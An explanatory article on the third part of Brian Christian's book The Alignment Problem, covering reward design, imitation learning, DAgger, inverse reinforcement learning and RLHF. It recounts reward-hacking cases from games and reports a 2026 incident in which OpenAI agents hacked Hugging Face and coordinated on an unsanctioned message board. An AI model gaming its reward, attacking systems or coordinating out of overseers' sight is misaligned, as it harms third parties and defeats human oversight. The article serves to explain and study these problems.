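# Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem" on imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and uncertainty

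## The book, its third part and the problem it addresses

*The Alignment Problem* is a 2020 book by the American writer and researcher Brian Christian about efforts to make artificial intelligence (AI) do what people want. Its subject is machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data or experience, without a programmer spelling out each step. Such a program needs its goal as a number to raise or lower, and the alignment problem is that most of what people care about does not come as a number. In Wiblin and Harris's *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian explained that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed the word "alignment" in 2014 from economists, who in the 1980s had studied how to align the incentives of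 two parties to a contract.

Christian could not decide whether he was more a writer or a scientist, so he took a double major in computer science and philosophy at Brown University, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Thinking outside the bot*. He then earned a master's in creative writing at the University of Washington, where he studied nonfiction and poetry. *The Alignment Problem*, which is about values, is the third of his books on what people can learn about themselves from computers. The first, *The Most Human Human* (2011), is about communication, and the second, *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, is about making decisions. *The Alignment Problem* won a science communication award from the US National Academies, as Christian notes in *Bio / Contact*, the biography page of his website.

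The book has three parts. "Prophecy" covers systems that already sort and judge people, such as résumé screeners and programs that make parole recommendations, and the bias in them. "Agency" covers programs that act in an environment and learn from rewards, along with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about such learning in animals and children. "Normativity" covers ways for a machine to learn what people want when nobody can write it down. Its chapters, "Imitation", "Inference" and "Uncertainty", discuss machines that copy people, infer their goals, or stay unsure what those goals are. This partshifts the focus from how to build a machine that is good at pursuing its objective, which is largely the question until then, to how to build one that pursues ours.

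Christian began working full-time on the book in 2016. By then, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned about AI far more capable than people, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned about unfair algorithms already in use. Christian wanted to describe how researchers responded to these dangers and teach readers some machine learning along the way. He also suspected that research on both dangers addressed the same problem, since a crude parole formula and a giant language model both have to do what their makers intend. About half the people he suggested this to agreed.

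Christian interviewed roughly 100 people and turned what they told him into stories. He told Wiblin and Harris that he hoped readers would conclude by osmosis that there is a problem, so he mostly stayed out of the argument over whether one exists. He was not much interested in interviewing people who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away. The book is therefore a good history of what researchers tried, but it offers little of the case against them.

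The book's history also stops early, because Christian handed the manuscript to his editor in October 2019. Once the pages were in type the following spring, he could only replace a passage with one that fit the same space. The language models he discusses are mainly word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. He said a rewrite in 2021 would have had more on Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and the chatbots that came after it. He also dropped a planned tenth chapter, on machines that serve many people who want different things, because the book was already some 18 months late. "Normativity" therefore deals mostly with the simpler case of one person and one machine.

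### Where Christian stands

Christian is involved in the field he describes. According to *Research*, another page of his website, he has been affiliated since 2020 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Russell leads, and has been a research fellow there since 2026. One of the main ideas of the third part is Russell's proposal that a machine should remain unsure of its objective, and Christian writes about it almost as a colleague of Russell's. He also worked on a doctorate at Oxford between 2023 and 2026, with a thesis called *What Humans Want*, and he studies reward models, the learned scoring rules that companies use to train chatbots.

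In 2021 Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he was more hopeful than not, though he found it hard to separate this judgement from his naturally optimistic temperament. Much of his evidence concerned the growth of the field. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, researchers who said in 2016 that they worked on safety got puzzled looks; a year later the conference had a day-long workshop on it. Some experiments that might easily have failed had also worked. He worried about whether companies with products to sell would keep paying for safety research.

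Christian felt closer to Dario Amodei than to any of his other interviewees. Amodei had just left OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. He had agreed early on that fairness and safety were closely related technical problems. He was also the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned rather abstract worries into tasks that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Both men expected advanced AI to develop from familiar machine learning. Christian thought it would arrive gradually, in a "slow takeoff", and that researchers were more or less able to align the systems of the day.

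The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group, held nearly the opposite view. As Wiblin summarised it, MIRI expected leaps in capability, possibly very sudden ones, and believed that nobody could make current methods safe once they became powerful. Christian agreed with neither point, but he still thought MIRI's 20 or 30 staff were too few given the stakes, and said he would be less worried if several hundred people were working on the problem. He gave a similar answer to the sceptics at the other end of the debate, saying that if they were right, society would have wasted a few tens of millions of dollars on an insurance policy. This argument is strong while spending is so small, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend once safety research competes for large sums.

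### How reinforcement learning works

The ideas in "Normativity" start from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. One of Christian's favourite examples, which he described to Wiblin and Harris, comes from the 1990s, when Danish researchers wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination.

The program is the agent. It observes a situation (where the bicycle is, how far it leans), chooses an action (steer slightly left, say), and so affects what it observes next. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. At the start the policy is usually random, and the bicycle falls over. The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each situation or action, for instance 100 points for reaching the destination and nothing for anything else. As Christian explains in *Computational Frameworks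 for Human Care* (2025), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, the agent learns to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, often with a discount on later ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come.

This is harder than ordinary machine learning, in which a program looks at a picture, guesses "dog" and is immediately told the right answer. Nobody tells the cyclist which movement is right. If it does arrive, after thousands of small movements, it receives 100 points but no hint about which movements earned them.

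A technique called temporal difference learning eases the difficulty. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward it can still expect and learns whenever that estimate changes. Suppose it expects 60 points, leans too far into a bend, and now expects 40. The drop of 20 counts against the lean immediately, even if the bicycle recovers and reaches its destination. Christian gives the example of a forecaster who on Monday puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% and on Tuesday at 60%. The forecaster can learn from the revision without waiting for Friday.

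The same idea solved a puzzle in neuroscience. Researchers had found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when a monkey found a piece of fruit. After a while the firing stopped, although the monkey still found fruit and wanted it. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the pattern. The neurons were tracking changes in the monkey's prediction, so they didn't fire for fruit it fully expected.

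Reinforcement learning has a strong engineering record. Programs that learned this way mastered backgammon in the 1990s, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while the Danish researchers had to make up their own scoring.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

The cycling program earned 100 points for reaching its destination and nothing before that. A rider who steers at random practically never arrives, so the program had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress towards the destination. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

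Circling can earn more points than riding to the destination. Suppose the destination is 200 metres away, each metre of progress earns one point, arriving earns 100, and future rewards are not discounted. Riding straight there earns 300 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across earns 10 points a lap, so a circling rider passes that total on the 31st lap and can keep earning points indefinitely. If the rider also loses a point for each metre in the wrong direction, a lap earns 10 − 10 = 0 points, and riding to the destination becomes the better choice. In the 1990s, theorists including Russell worked out the general rule that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are tied to states of the world, so that the agent gains points on entering a good state and loses them on leaving it.

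Griffiths, Christian's co-author, ran into the problem at home. He praised his small daughter for sweeping up some rubbish with a toy brush and pan, when he should have praised the clean floor. She promptly tipped the rubbish back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up again.

Christian retells two more cases in the *Daedalus* essay. As graduate students in the 1990s, David Andre and Astro Teller built a program to play soccer. To help it learn to score, they gave it a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. The program learned to approach the ball and vibrate its paddle, "taking possession" many times a second. In 2016 Amodei, at OpenAI, worked with a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. Laps, track position and the places of the other boats were too complicated to put into a formula, so he trained the agent to maximise the game's points, assuming that a boat with a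 lot of points would race well. The agent veered off the course into a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and drove in haphazard circles there indefinitely.

Christian considers these cases mathematically the same, since in each an agent can earn points repeatedly by going round a loop. That seems right, but they need different fixes. Andre and Teller could have deducted points for losing the ball, and the Danes could have deducted them for riding away from the goal. No such adjustment would have fixed Amodei's race, because his points had replaced the real objective instead of adding to it, and an agent could maximise them without ever finishing a lap.

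These anecdotes come from games and simulations, where somebody noticed the problem and nobody got hurt, and they don't show how often a reward function goes wrong. Still, Christian told Wiblin and Harris that every researcher has their own stories like these, and that closing one loophole tends to uncover the next. Russell has come to argue that people should not design rewards by hand at all, because they cannot predict the loopholes an agent will find, and Christian thought that was "generally" right.

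The problem has since turned up outside games. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes reward hacking, the exploiting of loopholes in a scoring rule, among its lessons for alignment and describes it as a common problem in training and evaluations. Christian has also written about the case, in *An unexamined cause of the OpenAI Hugging Face hacking incident: Its binary performance metric*. A binary metric records only two outcomes, such as pass and fail.

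For some tasks, it is also hard to write down any reward function worth trying, even one with loopholes. Christian gives the example of keeping a home tidy. Most people could not say what number should go up when a room is tidy, or by how much when someone puts a book back on its shelf. But they can tidy the room, and a machine can watch them do it.

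## Learning from demonstrations, by copying actions or inferring goals

A machine that watches someone tidy a room can copy the person's actions, which is called imitation learning, or it can work out what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that goal in its own way.

Driving shows why copying is attractive. In a passage of the book quoted by Grabb (2024), in a review also titled *The Alignment Problem*, Christian lists some of what a driver has to weigh: getting there quickly but not too far over the speed limit unless there is a reason, and staying in the middle of the lane unless there is a cyclist. Turning all this into points would be tedious, and it is much easier to say "Watch how I drive. Do it like this." The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a smaller example from robotics, how firmly to grip a wet cup.

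### Pomerleau's self-steering van

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) explains that the network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 directions, from sharp left to sharp right. To train it, a person drove at about 4 miles an hour for five minutes while the computer adjusted the network to match the driver's steering more closely. The network could then steer along parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

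Pomerleau did not program the network with a description of a road. It learned to detect the painted lines on a highway and the edges of a single-lane road. An earlier version learned from simulated roads in half an hour. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau compared this with the many months his colleagues had spent programming a system that drove about as well.

Pomerleau (1992) later reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a network trained on two miles of highway had driven 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles an hour. Christian told Wiblin and Harris about a more daring trip, in which Pomerleau set off in a military Hummer around sunrise on a Sunday and let the network steer for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie. The network ran on a computer with a tenth of the processing power of the first Apple Watch, and it did not change lanes or control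 the accelerator or brakes.

### How small errors cascade

People who drive well stay in the middle of the road, so their driving contains no examples of getting back there. If a network trained to copy them slightly misjudges a bend, the car ends up at an odd angle and the camera shows a view that never came up in training, so the next steering command is likely to be worse. Researchers call this cascading errors, or compounding errors.

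Pomerleau anticipated this problem, writing in 1988 that the network would need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. He shifted each camera image sideways in software to produce 14 extra views of the road from the wrong position, then calculated the steering that would bring the van back. Christian mentions a Swiss group that did something similar to teach a small drone to follow a trail, using a hiker in the Alps who wore one camera facing forward and two at an angle.

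These tricks work when somebody knows beforehand what a mistake will look like and how to correct it. That is easy for a van that has drifted half a metre to the left, but harder for rare events, such as a car overtaking. A four-minute training run hardly ever includes these events, and they could make ALVINN drive erratically.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad the cascade can get. Say that the copier picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, and that the task lasts T steps. The copier can go wrong at any of the T steps. In the worst case, one mistake leaves it so lost that it gets all the remaining steps wrong too, up to T of them. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most

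T × ε × T = εT²

If mistakes grow with the square of the number of steps, a copier with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's own path would make 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes in 100 steps.

If the copier is just as accurate in the situations it gets itself into, and each mistake adds at most u mistakes to the total when an expert takes over afterwards, the bound becomes uεT. With u at 1, this is 1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes, a hundredth of the earlier figure. u is small when mistakes can be corrected, as when a kart that has drifted towards the kerb steers back, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

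### How DAgger corrects them

The method that Ross and his colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the copier used to its own mistakes. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the computer records each situation together with the expert's action.
2. The computer trains a policy to reproduce those actions.
3. The new policy performs the task itself. For every situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
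4. The computer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and at the end the researchers keep the policy that does best in tests.

Ross tried this on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. Ordinary copying got no better with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. After five rounds of training with DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained by ordinary copying kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped well before reaching them, so the program had no examples of what to do when standing next to one.

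Christian and Wiblin describe DAgger as passing control of a car back and forth at random between the person and the machine. Ross and colleagues treat this mixing as optional. Their kart experiment used none after the first lap, and a little mixing helped only slightly in the Mario game. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls DAgger a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

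### What later theory changed

The εT² bound is still correct as a worst case, but copying often does better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copiers trained with logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. The copier gives each possible action a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the expert took. The penalty is about 0.01 if that probability was 99%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

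Their proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the copier and the expert first disagree, they visit the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Each demonstration is a whole run, and extra demonstrations reduce that chance for long tasks as well as short ones. For a given number of demonstrations, the expected loss then grows in proportion to T, not T². No method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in general.

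The result depends on three conditions: the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copier can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the copier uses the same parameters at every step. Most neural networks meet the last condition. It is much less safe to assume that a robot can represent the policy of a person who sees and feels more than it does.

Imitation is also difficult in physical control, because a steering angle can take any value and the imitator never matches it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The demonstrations may fit two different versions of the physics, and corrections that steady one version can destabilise the other. Their proof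 covers simple, smooth policies. In their simulations, policies did better when they committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). They also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

DAgger has a further advantage when the teacher is imperfect. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher that is good at the task but makes random mistakes. If it makes a mistake on one step in five, only about one in a thousand of its 31-step demonstrations will be free of mistakes. They proved that the number of demonstrations a copier needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task if it learns only from recordings, but grows only polynomially if it can ask the teacher about situations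 it has reached itself. Language-model developers already use this second approach when a small model writes an answer and a larger one assesses it step by step. In tests on arithmetic and school maths problems with a noisy teacher, asking the teacher in this way clearly beat training on its recorded answers. The case for DAgger therefore depends less on the length of the task than it seemed to in 2010, and more on the flaws of teachers and copiers.

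### What copying preserves

A learner that copies perfectly may still copy the wrong things. Christian described to Wiblin and Harris a series of experiments in which an adult opens two latches on a plastic box and takes out some food. Only the second latch does anything. If the box is transparent, chimpanzees see this and skip the first latch, but three-year-old children open both. The children can say which part is silly, but they do it anyway, even when the experimenter tells them not to, and five-year-olds do this more than three-year-olds. Psychologists call this over-imitation.

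Christian's explanation is that the children open the useless latch because they are thinking about the adult's reasons, even though copying it makes them look less clever than the chimpanzees. The adult knows the children can see that the latch is useless, so the children assume that opening it must matter somehow. If there is an obvious reason for the extra action, such as an injury the adult has to work around, children leave it out. So they are already inferring intentions while they copy, which ALVINN could not do.

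Wiblin pointed out that blind copying often served our ancestors well. A strange step in a recipe may remove a poison that takes years to do harm, and a cook who skips the step won't find out in time. But this benefit depends on the world staying much the same. Christian added that copying also works badly when we want the world to change. A company that hopes to hire a more diverse group of engineers than it did in the 1990s should not train its résumé screener on its decisions from that decade, because the screener will repeat them.

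A learner that copies may also be stuck at its teacher's level. SuperSummary's *The Alignment Problem*, a study guide to the book, recounts how Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that could beat him by 1959 but could not come up with its own strategies. Copying an expert can also fail because a beginner may start something that only an expert can finish. The guide gives Garry Kasparov's example of chess players who memorise moves without understanding them and are lost once those moves run out.

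AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players by learning to imitate its own search. The original AlphaGo had learned which moves looked promising from about 50 million positions in games between strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero used no human games. One of its neural networks quickly suggests promising moves, and a search then explores tens or hundreds of thousands of positions that could follow before choosing one. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice. As the network's suggestions improve, the search chooses better moves, which the network then learns to predict.

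Iterated amplification, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, applies the same loop to questions whose answers have no score. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then trains to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved assistant helps with harder questions in the next round. In principle, this could produce answers that no person could have demonstrated. But the rules of Go always determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won, and a question about what is fair has no such check. A mistake in an early round may therefore go unnoticed, and later assistants may copy it.

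### Inferring the goal

Russell began thinking about goal inference in the 1990s because, according to SuperSummary, he wondered why people in different cultures and periods all walk in much the same way. Imitation might not fully explain it. Perhaps the human gait is the best solution to some problem, which raises the question of what it is best at. In 1998 he proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to answer such questions, and he noted that econometricians had already done related work, as Christian mentions in his *Daedalus* essay.

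Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL starts with a policy, in the form of somebody's behaviour, and looks for the reward function. Write V(π, R) for the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect to collect under a reward function R. If π* is the person's policy and the person acts optimally, then

V(π*, R) ≥ V(π, R) for every other policy π

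and the task is to find an R that makes this true. Andrew Ng and Russell described the full set of such reward functions, along with three methods for choosing among them, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects zero, so any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but sensible ones conflict as well. Suppose a woman walks to her kitchen every morning. She may value the coffee there or the morning sun, and both explanations fit. The difference doesn't matter until somebody moves the coffee machine into the hall. If she wanted the coffee, a robot that inferred she wanted the sun will then wait for her in the wrong room.

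Ng and Russell added rules for breaking ties. One favours reward functions under which the person's action beats the next best by a wide margin, according to lecture slides by Martin. Another favours reward functions that are zero in most situations, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). These rules always pick a reward function, but the person's real one need not have either property.

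In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed a method that works despite the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be speed, distance from other cars and time spent in the right-hand lane. If the agent's long-run totals for every feature match the demonstrator's, it must earn the same reward whatever the weights are. It can therefore drive as well as the demonstrator without knowing exactly what the demonstrator values. They showed this in a very simplified driving simulator. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world, that the demonstrator acts optimally, and that someone has listed the right features.

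By the late 2000s, Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues at Stanford had a more dramatic success with a radio-controlled helicopter that learned stunts from human pilots. The system used the pilots' attempts to infer a reward function for what they were trying to do, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to find the controls that achieved it. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that even when a pilot failed to pull off a trick, the system could identify the trick and perform it better. A pure copier would have learned the failed attempt. The task suited the approach, though, because a couple of dozen numbers, such as position and speed, are enough to describe a helicopter in flight.

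### Are goals simpler than actions?

Christian argues for inferring goals because "often our goals are simpler than our actions". A driver has to respond to endless arrangements of other cars, and no set of demonstrations will cover them all. But the driver's goal, he says, is fairly simple: above all avoid crashing, then keep moving, keep to the speed limit and stay on the right unless overtaking. In soccer the goal is simpler still, since a team only has to put the ball in the net. An agent that knows the goal can work out what to do in a situation nobody has shown it.

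This is in tension with Christian's case for copying, in which driving involves so many exceptions that nobody can write down the goal. Both descriptions are partly true, since a few rules were enough for a simulated highway, but a real street also has cyclists, stopped cars and good reasons to break the rules. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a similar middle position. A reward is often easier to specify than the steps of a task, but even putting a peg into a hole is hard to reward properly when the robot sees only pixels, and most real tasks are far more complicated. Christian himself says it is much harder to represent what people want from a text summary than from a loop-the-loop.

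A simple goal is also not enough, because the agent still has to learn how to achieve it. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the exponential errors they described also affect IRL if the agent has only the recordings and cannot practise. Foster and colleagues point to work in which IRL performs better on long tasks, but there the agent either knows how its environment behaves or can try things out in it. Some of what IRL seems to gain from knowing the goal may therefore come from practice.

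The two approaches have partly merged since. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes adversarial imitation, in which a network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The agent copies the expert by practising against a learned score. For current systems, then, the choice between copying actions and inferring goals may matter less than whether they can practise and get corrections.

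### When behaviour misstates what a person wants

If a man drinks every evening and wishes he didn't, an IRL system that assumes people act optimally will infer that he values drinking and help him do more of it. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction who has noticed apps learning to show them pictures of drinks because they stare at them. He says apps record how many milliseconds an image stays on the screen, so a person doesn't have to click. In the *Daedalus* essay, Christian calls an IRL system an "enabler" when its user is a compulsive gambler or shopper.

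More observation may not settle what the man wants. Suppose he pours all his alcohol down the sink one morning. This suggests that he wants to stop drinking, but everything he has done is equally consistent with his liking alcohol in the evening and disliking it in the morning.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. Three very different pairs produce exactly the same evenings:

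- The man wants to drink, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants not to drink, and he always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing at all, and he drinks by reflex.

No amount of behaviour can rule out any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. A true account of the man would have to describe temptation, habit and regret, which takes a lot of detail. The three crude accounts need hardly more than a description of what he does, so a preference for simplicity tends to favour them.

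The usual reply is that people understand each other anyway, because they share assumptions about how minds work. If a man says while sober that he wants to stop drinking, and then reaches for a bottle, we take his statement as the better guide to his wishes. This is a good reply, and Armstrong and Mindermann would accept most of it, since their point was that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Asking the man what he wants does not avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and somebody still has to decide how far to trust it.

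In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulations to test whether a machine could learn people's biases instead of having them built in. They made extra assumptions, for instance that the machine already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximate planner it required lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

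Christian suggests showing people the values a system has attributed to them, so that the drinker can say it has misunderstood. He also thinks researchers lack good formal models of second-order desires, the wishes people have about their own wishes. He worries about a period in which machines get very good at serving an "impoverished model of what people want". The proof supports his worry, because a system that only watches can become increasingly confident about the wrong goal. His remedy seems right for the drinker, who knows he wants to stop, but it will help less with wishes people have never put into words.

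IRL also needs somebody who can at least attempt the task. A frail person can't show a robot how to lift them, for example. Researchers who wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip in 2017 had the same problem, so they taught it by having people choose between video clips.

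## Learning from human comparisons

Most people can't do a backflip, steer a jointed robot through one with a joystick, or write down the forces and angles involved, but they can recognise one when they see it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this ability is enough to teach a machine. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, whose boat-racing agent had driven in circles in a harbour the year before.

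### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

The pupil was Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Its training ran in a loop:

1. The robot moves according to its current policy, which at first means twitching at random.
2. The computer shows a person two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the one that looks more like a backflip or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the computer discards the pair.
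3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give more reward to the kind of movement the person picked.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of this learned reward, and the robot produces new clips.

After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. By then it had practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The reward model scored the movements that no person saw, so nobody had to watch all 70 hours. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip.

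Before the backflip, the team had tested the method on tasks that already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the agent. The judges for these tests were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the real score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gave points only for passing one.

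Christian told Wiblin and Harris that Christiano and Leike had not expected the backflip to work. He called it a "very, very encouraging waypoint", because people had given a machine a goal they could neither demonstrate nor define. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing roughly $25.

### How a choice becomes a reward

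The researchers asked people to compare clips because their answers were more consistent than when they scored clips one at a time. Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, so the team derived them from the comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this formula, the gap between two clips' rewards predicts how often a person will prefer one to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

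Write rA and rB for the total rewards that the reward model gives to clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, P is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, P is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every clip's reward would change nothing.

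Training compares these predictions with people's choices, using the same logarithmic penalty as many imitation learners. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B, and training adjusts the rewards to reduce these penalties. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, the team also assumed that one answer in ten was random. This changes the 73% prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and keeps every prediction at or below 95%, which limits how much a mistaken answer can distort the rewards.

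People also have to keep comparing the agent's behavior while it learns. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model had not been trained on the situations that a better player gets into. One agent trained this way on *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. DAgger fixes a similar problem in imitation by asking an expert what to do in situations the learner itself has reached.

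### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI soon applied the method to language. As Christian recounts in his *Daedalus* essay, it asked crowd-workers which of two summaries of a document was better, or which of two answers they preferred. It trained a reward model on their choices, then trained a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process used to train ChatGPT and many later chatbots. Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

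A chatbot needs one safeguard that the robot did not. It starts as a base model, a language model that has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, and if it chased reward without restraint it could lose its command of language. Developers therefore penalise it for moving too far from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training aims for:

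new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A's reward is higher by 1. The trained model then gives A 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5.

Christian sees RLHF as changing the relationship between person and machine. A system trained by inverse reinforcement learning adopts the goals of the person it observes, whereas one trained by RLHF produces the answer that "would be maximally approved of by a focus group". He calls this "a sort of democratic notion of care, for better or worse". He leaves open how much say governments, companies, paid raters and individual users should each have. Raters have less say than the word "democratic" suggests, because they follow the developer's guidelines.

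### People who want different things

Christian dropped a tenth chapter that would have dealt with this problem. He told Wiblin and Harris that on an early visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he was struck to see Nick Bostrom reading a textbook on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. One of the theory's discouraging results is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

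A reward model can run into the same problem with only three raters. Suppose the first ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this, since A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. The formula fits these preferences best when all three answers get the same reward. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one each time.

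Simpler disagreements cause problems too. If 60% of raters like a blunt answer and 40% like a gentle one, the formula gives the blunt answer a reward about 0.41 higher, which is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. A chatbot that pursues this reward hard enough will be blunt with everybody. The reward would be the same if every rater chose the blunt answer 60% of the time, so it doesn't show that there are two groups.

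Christian mentioned a parent whose Spotify recommendations were ruined when a two-year-old used the account. He thought a future system might notice two sets of tastes and model them separately. Separate models suit music, because the parent and the child can each have their own songs, but they help less when a company has to choose one policy for everyone.

Christian's largest hope for comparisons faced this difficulty. He thinks societies make the same mistake as the designers of the boat race. They choose a target such as quarterly profits or GDP per head, which matches what people care about until they push it too hard. Then something they left out, such as the climate, suffers. He wondered whether people could instead judge which of two hypothetical societies was flourishing more, so that a machine could work out what this implied for GDP and inequality. He called the idea "a little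 bit dreamy".

It is a good criticism of GDP but a doubtful use of the method. Anyone can see within a couple of seconds whether a robot has landed a backflip, but a society's faults take decades to appear, and people disagree about which ones matter. Christian himself said it would not be simple to ask which of two imaginary *New York Times* front pages from 2030 showed a happier world. Wiblin added that people have long known that maximising profit harms the climate, and that the harm continues because some groups gain from it and the rest fail to coordinate. Christian called this "totally fair".

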